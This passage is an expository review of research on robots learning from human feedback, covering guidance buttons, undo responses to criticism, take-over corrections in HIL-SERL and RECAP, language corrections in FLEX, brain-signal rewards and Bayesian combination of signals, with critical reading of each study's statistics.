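She then compared 11 ordinary players who had the guidance button with 17 who could only send feedback. The table gives the averages from both tests.

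| Measure | Expert, feedback only | Expert, with guidance | Players, feedback only | Players, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
| Failed rounds | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed rounds before the first cake | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

The expert needed 39% fewer actions with guidance, and the ordinary players needed 55% fewer. Thomaz also measured the share of time Sophie spent in useful states, meaning those on a route to the cake at most 25% longer than the shortest one. For the ordinary players, this share rose from 60.3% to 72.4%.

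All of these tests were one-tailed, but every difference in the table would also be significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test. The expert's results show only what guidance can do for a trainer who designed the algorithm. The ordinary players' results are more relevant to other people, but the comparison between the two groups has a weakness.

Thomaz randomly assigned her online players to different versions of the game, but she doesn't describe random assignment for the guidance experiment. She recruited additional people for the guidance group and compared their logs with those of people who had played without guidance. The comparison group may have come from the first study, in which 17 players taught Sophie the task. If so, the two groups also had different instructions, and the program had credited the earlier players' anticipatory rewards to the wrong actions. A guidance button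 would then have helped both by giving Sophie useful directions and by keeping misleading rewards out of the update, and the test can't separate these effects.

It also can't show whether people stop sending anticipatory rewards once they have another way to guide, a question the garden experiments left open. Thomaz had detected such rewards from the objects players attached them to, but the new version didn't let players attach rewards to objects. A player could still have pressed "good" to urge Sophie towards the bowl, but it would have looked like any other reward in the log.

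Thomaz points out that fewer failures are especially valuable for a physical robot, which may not survive many of them. But guidance reduced the ordinary players' failures by shortening the training, not by making individual actions safer. Dividing the averages gives 2.3 failures per 100 actions without guidance and 3.2 with it. In the expert's sessions, the rate fell slightly with guidance, from 2.9 to 2.5. Guidance can spare a robot some damage over its whole training, but someone standing next to it can't assume its next move is less likely to go wrong.

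### Disapproval as an instruction

Thomaz also gave disapproval a second function. In her view, praise means only that the last action was good, while criticism means that the action was bad and that the robot should now correct it. Ordinary Q-learning uses criticism only as a judgement of the last action.

Suppose Sophie is holding the eggs and turns from the table to the oven, and the player sends −1. The value of that turn falls from 0 to −0.3, so she is less likely to repeat it in a later round. But she is still facing the oven with the eggs, and if she puts them in, the round ends in disaster.

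With the undo response, Sophie reverses her last action, if she can, after any reward below −0.25. She turns back, puts down what she just picked up, or picks up what she just put down. She can't reverse the use of one object on another, such as pouring flour into the bowl. The program still updates the value of the criticised action as usual. In the example, Sophie turns away from the oven before she can put the eggs in, so the player has directed her next action without needing another button.

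Thomaz tested this online by randomly assigning 97 players to play with or without the undo response. To keep the game short, she removed the bowl and spoon, so Sophie only had to put the flour and eggs in the tray and the tray in the oven.

| Measure | Without undo | With undo | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rounds | 6.94 | 4.37 | below 0.001 |
| Failed rounds before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.87 | below 0.001 |
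| Actions before the first cake | 208.9 | 164.9 | 0.01 |
| Total actions | 255.7 | 224.2 | 0.095 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | 0.01 |

The drop in total actions could easily be due to chance, as a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.19. The drop in failures is much more convincing. Shorter training doesn't fully explain it, because failures per 100 actions also fell, from 2.7 to 1.9. Random assignment makes this better evidence than the test of the guidance button.

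The experiment shows that undoing a criticised action is useful in this kitchen, but it doesn't show that players meant "go back". Stepping back from a mistake would help Sophie avoid disasters even if "bad" had only meant "that was wrong". The visible reaction may also have affected how people taught. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article *Teachable robots*, the undo response helped players feel that Sophie wasn't ignoring their negative rewards.

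Undoing the last action isn't always the right response. If the player also criticises the reversal, Sophie reverses that too, so a player who is unhappy about something else could keep her moving back and forth. A kitchen robot can undo dropping a cup by picking it up, but not if the cup has broken.

In some tasks, criticism means that the robot should continue. Thomaz also worked with Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learned to press buttons through a spoken dialogue. When Leonardo finishes an attempt, it leans forward with its ears up and waits for a comment. Suppose the task is to turn on two buttons and it has turned on only one. If the teacher says "not quite", the robot leaves that button on and waits for the teacher to lead it through the missing step. It then stores the completed sequence as a new example of the task. Undoing the first press would have removed a correct part of the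 work. Thomaz concludes that a robot will probably need both responses, undoing and continuing, but the designer must still decide when each one applies.

### A separate way to encourage

Thomaz suspected that Sophie's first players gave more positive than negative rewards partly because they wanted to encourage her. According to MacQuarrie's summary, the rewards became more evenly balanced in a version of the game where players could direct a reward at Sophie herself instead of at the situation in general.

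We would expect this if part of the surplus had been encouragement that players could now send separately. But MacQuarrie gives no figures, so the result only weakly supports Thomaz's explanation. If that explanation is right, a program could recognise encouragement and leave it out of the update.

### A physical robot that sorts magnets

Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, took the method from a game to a physical robot. Nao, a small humanoid, sat at a table and had to sort magnetic objects into two cups by whether they were plain or patterned. One of its eleven actions took a picture of the object in front of it, and the others moved its arms or made its hands pick up, put down or drop something.

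The teacher watched through a webcam and could click on one of three zones of the table or on one of the robot's shoulders. A click on the left shoulder, for example, limited the robot to the five actions of its left arm. Suay (2016), whose doctoral thesis describes the experiment in more detail, defined the zones so that each one left the robot at least two kinds of action.

Learning with the original rule for choosing actions was too slow on the real robot, which needed over 80 minutes to learn even the easier version of the task. Suay therefore had the robot usually take the action with the highest value, but sometimes a random one, with the chance of a random action starting at 10% and falling to zero. The new rule also applied after a click, so what the robot had learned could influence its choice among the actions that guidance allowed.

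The easier version described each object with one feature, which gave 360 possible states. The harder version used four features and had 6,480 states. The robot now saw a green magnet and a yellow one as different kinds of object, and it had to learn that both were plain. Suay was the only teacher and ran three trials of each version with guidance and three without. The table shows the averages.

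| Measure | 360 states, no guidance | 360 states, guidance | 6,480 states, no guidance | 6,480 states, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |
| Actions | 134.7 | 82 | 366.7 | 201 |
| States visited | 22 | 11.3 | 68.7 | 42.7 |
| Sum of rewards | −44.7 | +16.7 | −74.7 | +58 |

Suay concludes that guidance helps more as the number of states grows. The training times support this, since guidance cut them by 22% in the easier version and 44% in the harder one (Suay's text gives 28% for the easier version, which doesn't match the times in the table). But the reduction in actions grew only from 39% to 45%, and the reduction in states visited fell from 48% to 38%. The time savings differed mostly because guidance slowed each action in the easier version, from about 8 seconds to 10, and hardly affected the speed in the harder one. The harder version also had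 less reliable descriptions of the objects, since moving a magnet slightly could change its features. The evidence that the number of states affects how much guidance helps is weak, because there were only three trials per condition and the teacher knew what the experiment was testing. The evidence that guidance helped in both versions is better, because actions, states visited and time all fell.

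In the last row, the rewards added up to a positive total with guidance and a negative one without it, even though the same teacher followed the same rules both times. People who guide a robot may therefore praise it more just because it makes fewer mistakes.

### Judging or advising

Thomaz's players and Suay could send approval in every condition, and in some they could also send guidance. Bignold and colleagues compared approval directly with guidance in their simulated car experiment, where the people who gave guidance were almost twice as accurate as those who gave approval.

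Bignold and colleagues also found that the advisers sent messages on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037), which the researchers interpret as a willingness to help for longer. Sessions ended when the student thought the car had learned its task or got tired of helping. The advisers were also more confident that their messages were correct, and rated the car higher for following them (p = 0.1146).

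The researchers set their significance threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value for that rating, citing the small number of participants. By the usual standard of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and in the number of steps with a message are significant, but the difference in the rating is not.

The advisers may have persisted because they could see the car respond. It always obeyed a "left" or "right" immediately, while approval only added 1 to its reward and disapproval subtracted 1. The researchers had also made the car learn slowly to give students time to teach it, so a judge could send many correct signals before seeing any improvement. Students might persist longer in judging a robot with an undo response, because it would also react immediately to their criticism. Most students in both groups were happy with the amount of time they had spent.

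Advice can also convey more per message. If a robot has eight possible actions, naming the right one provides three bits of information (log₂ 8), while a yes or no provides at most one. This advantage was small for the car, which could only accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither.

Judging's one advantage was that, before they began, the judges rated their understanding of the task higher than the advisers did (p = 0.054), although both groups of students had heard the same explanation of the car. The difference disappeared once they had used the system.

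The study measured how people teach and wasn't designed to compare how well the two cars learned. For that comparison, Bignold and colleagues cite tests of Advise by Griffith and colleagues, describing the tests as a comparison of suggested actions with judgements. But Advise also learned from judgements, so those tests can't show that a robot learns faster from guidance.

### The costs of guidance

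A robot has to wait for guidance before every action, whether or not the person gives any. Thomaz's results are given in actions, not minutes, so the time saved can only be estimated roughly. If the players without guidance took about half an hour, as players did in the first study, each of their 816 actions lasted about 2.2 seconds. If the guided players' actions lasted just as long, plus the 1.5-second pause for guidance, their 368 actions would have taken about 23 minutes. Guidance cut the number of actions by 55%, but by this estimate it cut the time by only about a quarter. At the same speed, the expert would have saved no time. The pause matters less for a slow machine such as Nao, whose actions took nearly ten seconds each.

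Guidance can also be wrong or late. The students who advised the car made most of their mistakes near the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes. Bignold and colleagues think the advice was usually right when the student decided on it but arrived after the car had passed the turning point. A separate channel for guidance therefore removes the confusion between past and future actions, but advice can still arrive late because people take time to react.

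A single wrong click wastes one of Sophie's actions, unless that action causes a disaster. The program doesn't store the click, and the player can still punish the result. Mistakes do more harm if a program stores advice and reuses it in similar situations, because one error then affects many later choices. Bignold and colleagues describe a remedy in which stored advice gradually loses influence unless the person repeats it, so the robot relies more and more on its own experience.

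Repeatedly steering a robot towards a mediocre solution can also prevent it from finding a better one. If someone always directs the kitchen robot to the cup's rim, it never finds out that the handle works better. Suay notes that when guidance leaves only one action, the person is effectively demonstrating the task, so the robot can't do better than its teacher and doesn't know what to do in situations the teacher never showed it.

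Guided Sophies visited half as many states as unguided ones, which Thomaz counts as an improvement in efficiency. But they also had less experience of anything off the usual route, and her results can't show whether this would matter if, for example, someone moved the bowl.

Allowing the robot more freedom also has a drawback. In a later study that Suay describes, 31 people taught a Nao to catch small toy bugs on a table, using three methods for ten minutes each. One method combined rewards with guidance. In another, the robot asked for help when it was unsure, and the person selected the exact action from a list. People got better results with this method than with rewards and guidance. Ten minutes is a short time for a robot that has to explore, so the result may not hold for longer training.

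A robot can also come to depend on guidance, because it learns almost nothing from a click alone. Suppose all of Sophie's values are at zero and a player clicks on the bowl but doesn't reward her for picking it up. The 0.04 step penalty lowers the action's value to 0.3 × (−0.04) = −0.012. Picking up the bowl now ranks slightly below actions Sophie has never tried, although the player has just told her to do it. If the player steers her through the whole recipe once with clicks alone, only the final action gains value from the finished cake. A program could avoid this by also treating the click as evidence that the action was right, but mistaken advice would then have lasting effects.

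A well-guided robot looks competent, so the player may not notice how little it has learned. Subtracting the failed rounds from the total suggests that in Thomaz's experiment, players who could guide Sophie saw her bake about three cakes before they stopped, while players who couldn't saw about ten. Those who guided her may have stopped sooner because she had learned faster, or because they credited her with what their guidance had done. To find out what a robot knows, the person has to stop guiding it for a while and watch.

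Thomaz argues that a robot should be able to explore by itself and still make full use of a person's help when one is there. Sophie can do this to some extent, because she uses her action values to choose what to do when nobody clicks. Thomaz developed the idea further with a version of Leonardo that explored because it was programmed to prefer novelty, practice and activity. It learned to flip switches and open boxes on its own, and a person could suggest an action by saying "try to" followed by the action and an object.

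With clicks and suggestions like these, a person can tell a robot which object or action to choose, but not how to carry the action out. That is enough for Sophie, because the game has only one way to pick up a tray. A real arm can grip a cup at many heights and angles, so someone who sees it reaching too high needs a way to tell it to go lower.

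## Corrections, take-overs and spoken advice in current robots

Someone who sees a robot arm reaching too high for a cup can take the controls and bring it down. They usually use a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper when pushed, pulled or twisted. The robot's program stops choosing actions while the person steers, and resumes from wherever they let go. A take-over shows the robot the whole movement, whereas Sophie's guidance button could only pick out an object. HIL-SERL and RECAP, two recent training methods, combine take-overs with a label for success or failure, so the robot receives both guidance and evaluation.

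### What a take-over tells the robot

Suppose the kitchen robot lowers its gripper towards a cup but drifts to the left. After two seconds the person takes over, steers the gripper back to the right, closes it on the handle and lets go. A program could draw four conclusions:

1. The person left the robot alone for two seconds, so its behaviour during that time was probably acceptable.
2. The person then interrupted, so what the robot was doing or about to do was poor.
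3. The person moved the gripper to the right, so that movement was better than the one the robot would have made from the same position.
4. The person let go once the gripper held the cup, so the robot could probably manage the rest.

None of these is certain. The drift began before the interruption, so some of the behavior that looked acceptable was not, and the program has as much trouble working out when the mistake began as it would if someone pressed "bad" late. A cautious person may also step in before anything has gone wrong. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, point out that the decision to intervene is subjective and doesn't always match whether the robot is succeeding. They also warn against treating the person's movement as ideal, because it may only be an acceptable way out of a bad position. For example, someone might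 grab a cup by the rim only because it is slipping.

The person's own movements are easier to interpret in one respect, because the program records each one with the position in which the person made it and doesn't have to work out which action the guidance refers to.

### HIL-SERL: take-overs as experience

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms to do delicate jobs such as inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns directly on the real robot from camera images.

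Before training, a person steers the robot to produce about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. A program learns from these to recognise success, and generally classifies more than 95% of test examples correctly. It then supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The person also gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while the person watches and takes over when needed, often at first and less as the robot improves.

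HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience, one that starts with the demonstrations and one that collects what happens during practice. The program puts the robot's own steps only in the practice store but puts steps from take-overs in both, and it draws half of its training examples from each store. If the demonstration store holds 2,500 steps and the practice store holds 10,000, each draw has a 0.5/10,000 chance of picking a particular step by the robot. The chance for a particular step from a take-over is 0.5/10,000 + 0.5/2,500, which is five times as high.

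The program therefore trains on the person's movements more often, but it estimates the value of both these and the robot's previous movements from the success signal, much as Sophie's program did when a player had chosen an object for her. It doesn't record the person's movements as good or the robot's as bad, so the robot can improve on its teacher by discovering that a quicker movement also succeeds.

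Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with a program that imitated people and had the same amount of human data. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test attempt on all 12 individual tasks, while the imitation program averaged 49.7%. The imitation program succeeded in 95% of attempts at pressing a cable into a clip, but in only 2% of attempts at fitting a timing belt onto pulleys using two arms. HIL-SERL took an average of 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for the imitation program. It needed between 1 and 2.5 hours of training for most tasks and 6 hours for the timing belt.

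This is strong evidence that a robot can learn more from the same human data by practising for reward than by copying. It doesn't show how much the take-overs contributed, because both programs had human help. Luo and colleagues consider corrections crucial for the harder tasks, but the robot also learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower from 30 demonstrations and no take-overs. The movement was too fast for anyone to correct usefully. Some results also rest on few attempts. The robot assembled a whole shelf ten times out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

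Luo and colleagues advise people to give a robot specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn that if a person keeps stepping in for long stretches and finishing the task, the program overestimates the value of the robot's behaviour and its learning can become unstable. This is probably because the robot's mistakes then lead to successes it couldn't have achieved alone, so take-overs meant as criticism make those mistakes look harmless.

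HIL-SERL has since become a standard for comparison. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests a newer method against it on five tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations for each. It measures both how often the robot succeeds and how much human intervention the method uses. Both measures matter because two robots with the same success rate may have taken very different amounts of a person's time.

### RECAP: take-overs as good examples

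The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses take-overs to improve a robot that can already do many tasks. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, RECAP.

The robot attempts a task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. An expert watches some of the attempts and can take over. The program turns the labels into a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. A second network learns to predict the total remaining reward, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

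The program uses these predictions to calculate the advantage of each movement, or how much better it is than the robot's usual behaviour. Suppose the network predicts that the kitchen robot is 60 steps from success, and ten steps later it predicts 45. The advantage of those ten steps is −10 − 45 + 60 = +5, because the robot is now five steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had fumbled the cup and the new prediction were 80, the advantage would be −10 − 80 + 60 = −30. In COACH a person supplies this number, whereas RECAP calculates it from labels for whole attempts.

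RECAP then marks each movement "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. The robot trains on all the movements with these marks attached, including the poor ones. When it later does the task, the program prompts it to produce "positive" movements.

RECAP makes an exception for take-overs, marking all the person's movements "positive" without calculating their advantage. This is reasonable if experts always correct the robot well, but Amin and colleagues themselves doubt that they do. They note that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections don't improve subtle aspects of the work such as speed. They therefore use take-overs mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would not have tried, and rely on its own attempts for the rest.

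The researchers tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso with a professional machine and assembling cardboard boxes. It more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and for the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These runs suggest that the improvement lasts beyond a short test. But the robot learned from its own attempts and from take-overs at the same time, so we can't tell from the overall gain how much each contributed.

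| | HIL-SERL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movements during a take-over | Program studies them more often and learns their value from success | Program always marks them as good |
| Robot's movements just before a take-over | Program learns their value from success | Program marks them by the change in predicted time to success |
| Source of the success label | A program trained on about 1,200 examples | A person |
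| Human input | 20–30 demonstrations for each task, plus take-overs | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks, then demonstrations, labels and optional take-overs for the chosen task |
| Main result | 100% success on 12 tasks, compared with 49.7% for imitation | More than twice as many completions per hour on the hardest tasks |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Most of HIL-SERL's tasks take a few seconds, while RECAP's robot has up to 500 seconds to fold a shirt with buttons and 600 to assemble a box.

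Both methods use the person's movements but ignore the disapproval implied by taking over. RECAP can still detect a mistake if the predicted time to success rises. But suppose the robot fumbles a cup, the person rescues it, and the attempt counts as a success 20 steps later. The prediction network then learns that such a fumble is 20 steps from success, although the cup would have hit the floor without the person's help.

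### Learning from the moment of a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald tried to recover this missing information by turning each correction into a set of comparisons between pairs of moments, some from before the person stepped in and some from after.

The pairs from after the intervention compare the person's corrected path with the one the robot had planned. The program divides each path into 30 points and assumes that every point on the corrected path is better than the corresponding point on the planned one. The pairs from before the intervention depend on a guess about why the person stepped in. The simplest version assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person intervened, so each moment was better than the next. Another version assumes that the behaviour improved before it got worse, and the program has to estimate when it peaked.

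From these pairs, a small neural network learns to give every moment a value, V, based on features such as progress towards the goal, smoothness, and how early an onlooker could tell where the arm was going. The probability that a person prefers moment a to moment b is

Θ((V(a) − V(b))/0.1)

where Θ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two moments of equal value each have a probability of 0.5. If a is worth 0.1 more, its probability is 0.84, and if it is worth 0.2 more, 0.98. The network adjusts its values to make the observed pairs likely.

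Wang and Fitzgerald used recordings of 120 people supervising a real robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down. The recordings contained 876 usable corrections. The researchers tested the learned values in two ways. In the first test, the program had to infer where the person wanted the object to go, choosing from a grid of points one centimetre apart. In the second, it had to predict how many seconds would pass before the person intervened. The table shows the results of their preliminary comparison. Lower numbers are better in both columns, and a goal error of 0 is a perfect match.

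| Assumption behind the pairs | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the intervention (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected path is better on average | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| The corrected path is better at each of 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Behaviour got worse until the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour improved to a peak, then got worse | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The person's movements were the better guide to the goal, while the timing of the intervention was easier to infer from the behaviour before it. The researchers combined the best version of each and compared the result with MILE-2V, their adaptation of an earlier method that also learns from when and how people intervene. The combined method did significantly better than MILE-2V on both tests (p < 0.001), but not significantly better than the best single version on either. It worked about as well for people whose corrections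 it had not trained on, so a robot might not have to learn each new user's habits from scratch.

The timing result seems to depend on how behaviour changed over time. When the researchers shuffled the order of the values before an intervention, predictions got worse for the combined method and for both assumptions about the behaviour beforehand.

But these tests were easier than a robot's real situation. The researchers gave the network the true goal during training, so it could learn anything that distinguished that goal from the others, even something people didn't care about. Every recording also contained an intervention, so the program had to predict when the person would step in, but not whether they would. The p-values describe differences between repeated training runs on the same 876 corrections, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a new group of people. Wang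 and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, which they name as the next step.

### Corrections in words

A take-over shows the robot a better path but not why it is better. If a person steers a coffee-carrying robot arm around a laptop, the robot might conclude that it should avoid laptops, keep to the left or take longer routes. The person could settle this by saying "don't spill coffee on my laptop".

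*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that uses such remarks to change what a robot takes into account. The robot scores a path by measuring features, such as the distance to the goal or to a bowl, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. It can learn the weights from demonstrations, but if it doesn't measure its distance to the laptop, it can't learn a weight for that distance, and no number of demonstrations will teach it to avoid laptops in general.

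FLEX passes each correction to a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, which can edit the list of features in three ways. It first adds a missing feature, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to measure it. It then generalises features that are too narrow, so that "laptop" becomes "electronic devices" and the robot will also protect a phone it encounters later. Finally, it masks features that don't matter. If the person earlier told the robot to go near the bowl and now says to forget about it, masking removes the old advice. The robot then learns new weights for the edited list from demonstrations.

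The researchers compared FLEX with three other methods. ALGAE can only add features. MFE starts with a long list of features and can only remove them. USF uses the same language model as FLEX, but to generate a complete new list in one go. In a simulated grid world, the robot had to avoid dangers such as a hot stove. A score of 1 means the robot took the best possible path, and 0 the worst.

| Method | Needs adding only | Needs generalising only | Needs adding and masking | Needs all three |
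|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| MFE | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| USF | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The researchers built these situations around FLEX's own three edits, so its lead over ALGAE and MFE isn't surprising. The comparison with USF is more informative, because USF could make any edit but did so unreliably. When the researchers tested each of FLEX's edits separately on 105 cases, the error rates were 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

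Twelve people then taught a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and MFE, with a different task for each, and gave five corrections in a row. They typed their corrections, so the study didn't test the effect of speech recognition errors. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for performing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). They also rated FLEX above MFE for understanding what they meant (p = 0.031), but differences in ease of use weren't significant.

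The researchers told participants which preferences to teach the robot and showed them the path it should take. In ordinary use, people would have to notice for themselves what was wrong and put it into words. Participants corrected the robot only in simulation because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended preferences from this data by the end of each sequence.

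FLEX depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for personal ones. If someone wants the robot to keep away from one bowl because it belonged to their grandmother, generalising the feature to all dishes would be a mistake. FLEX also assumes that a correction shows which features matter but not how much. If it already measured the distance to the laptop, it would learn nothing from "stay even further away from the laptop", although the person has asked for that distance to be given more weight.

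### Disapproval measured in the brain

Typing a correction or grabbing the controls takes effort. When people see something go wrong, their brains produce an electrical response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this response as a signal of disapproval that people don't have to send deliberately.

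Kim and colleagues used recordings of real brain signals to train a simulated robot arm. The recordings came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a real robot that sometimes acted against their expectations. Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise the error response, and its accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people, but only slightly above chance for some. They then replayed the recordings while the simulated arm learned to move a can past four obstacles. At each point, the arm received a reward of 1 − p, where p was the network's estimated probability of an error response, combined with the task's own rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

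In the last third of training, the arm guided by brain signals succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm given only the task's sparse rewards never succeeded, and one given detailed rewards written by the researchers succeeded in 54%. Kim and colleagues call the brain signals comparable to the detailed rewards, which is generous given the 15-percentage-point gap. Still, the result shows that weak and noisy judgements can be much better than none.

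The study doesn't show that someone could train a robot by watching it. None of the 12 people saw the simulated arm, so the program must have used some rule to choose which recording to replay after each movement, and the paper doesn't describe that rule. A live viewer would have to notice each mistake, and might react less strongly to a mistake after seeing it many times.

If the method did work live, it could avoid one ambiguity of the approval button. People use "good" to encourage a robot or suggest its next action, but they don't produce an error response on purpose. However, the response may be a reaction to anything unexpected, so a robot that found a surprising but better route could receive disapproval for it.

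### Several signals in one inference

A household robot might receive praise, a take-over and a remark about a laptop within the same minute. It could learn from each by a separate method, but the results might conflict. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative by Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) called reward-rational choice. It treats every signal as a choice that a person with a goal makes from a set of options.

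The options differ from signal to signal. Someone with two buttons chooses between "good", "bad" and silence. Someone correcting an arm chooses one path from all those they could have steered, and someone considering a take-over chooses between stepping in now and letting the robot carry on. The model assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the better it fits their goal:

P(choice | goal) = e^(β × fit of this choice) / sum of e^(β × fit) over all the options

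The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0, they choose at random. At β = 1, an option that fits one unit better than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. FLEX uses the same kind of formula to learn its weights from imperfect demonstrations.

Because every signal now says something about the same unknown goal, the program can combine them with Bayes' rule. Suppose the kitchen robot doesn't know whether a cup belongs in the upper or the lower rack of the dishwasher, and considers both equally likely. It lifts the cup a little and the person says "good", which is twice as likely if they want the upper rack. A moment later the person pushes the arm higher, which is three times as likely if they want the upper rack. The odds for the upper rack are

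1 × 2 × 3 = 6 to 1

so its probability is 6/7, or 0.86. The program never had to decide how many points of praise a push is worth. It could add a brain signal in the same way. An error response when the arm dips towards the lower rack might be four times as likely if the person wants the upper one, which would raise the odds to 24 to 1 and the probability to 0.96.

This is a general form of the communication account of teaching, because it treats every signal as a message to interpret. It can also include guidance, since an anticipatory reward is a choice that depends on what the robot should do next, provided the program's formula for praise allows for this.

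### When the program misreads a signal

The calculation gives a wrong result if the probabilities that go into it are wrong. Suppose the person pushed the arm up to clear a wine glass in its way. That push would be equally likely whichever rack they wanted, so it is not evidence about the rack. The correct odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67, but the program still calculates 0.86. Further pushes to clear the glass would increase the program's confidence, as repeated approval of the badly placed pot did in policy shaping.

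The program makes this error because it considers only two explanations, and avoiding a glass isn't one of them. Wang and Fitzgerald mention one remedy, by Bobu and colleagues, in which the robot estimates how well its current model can explain a correction. If neither goal explains a push well, the robot can give it less weight or ask what the person meant.

Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the signals are independent once the goal is known. If the person pushes the arm up and says "good" as it rises, they may just be pleased that the arm followed the push. In that case they would have said "good" whichever rack they wanted, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The program has to estimate how likely the praise was given both the goal and the earlier push.

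The problem grows quickly when a program divides one correction into many pieces. In Wang and Fitzgerald's method, a single corrected path produces 30 comparisons. If each favoured one goal by only 1.5 to 1, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 190,000 to 1. The researchers instead average the logarithms of the probabilities, which brings the odds back to 1.5 to 1. They also average the evidence from before and after the intervention instead of adding it. For the dishwasher, averaging would turn the ratios of 2 and 3 into 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.71. That is too cautious if the two signals are independent, but it limits the error if they are not.

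The meaning of a signal can also change with the circumstances. Metz and colleagues propose that a program should interpret feedback in light of the person's knowledge and tiredness, the interface and the robot's state. The interface matters because Coroiu and colleagues found in their virtual workshop that volunteered ratings reflected people's sense of safety better than requested ones. A program that used the same probabilities for both would overestimate how well a requested thumbs-up reflects the person's sense of safety.
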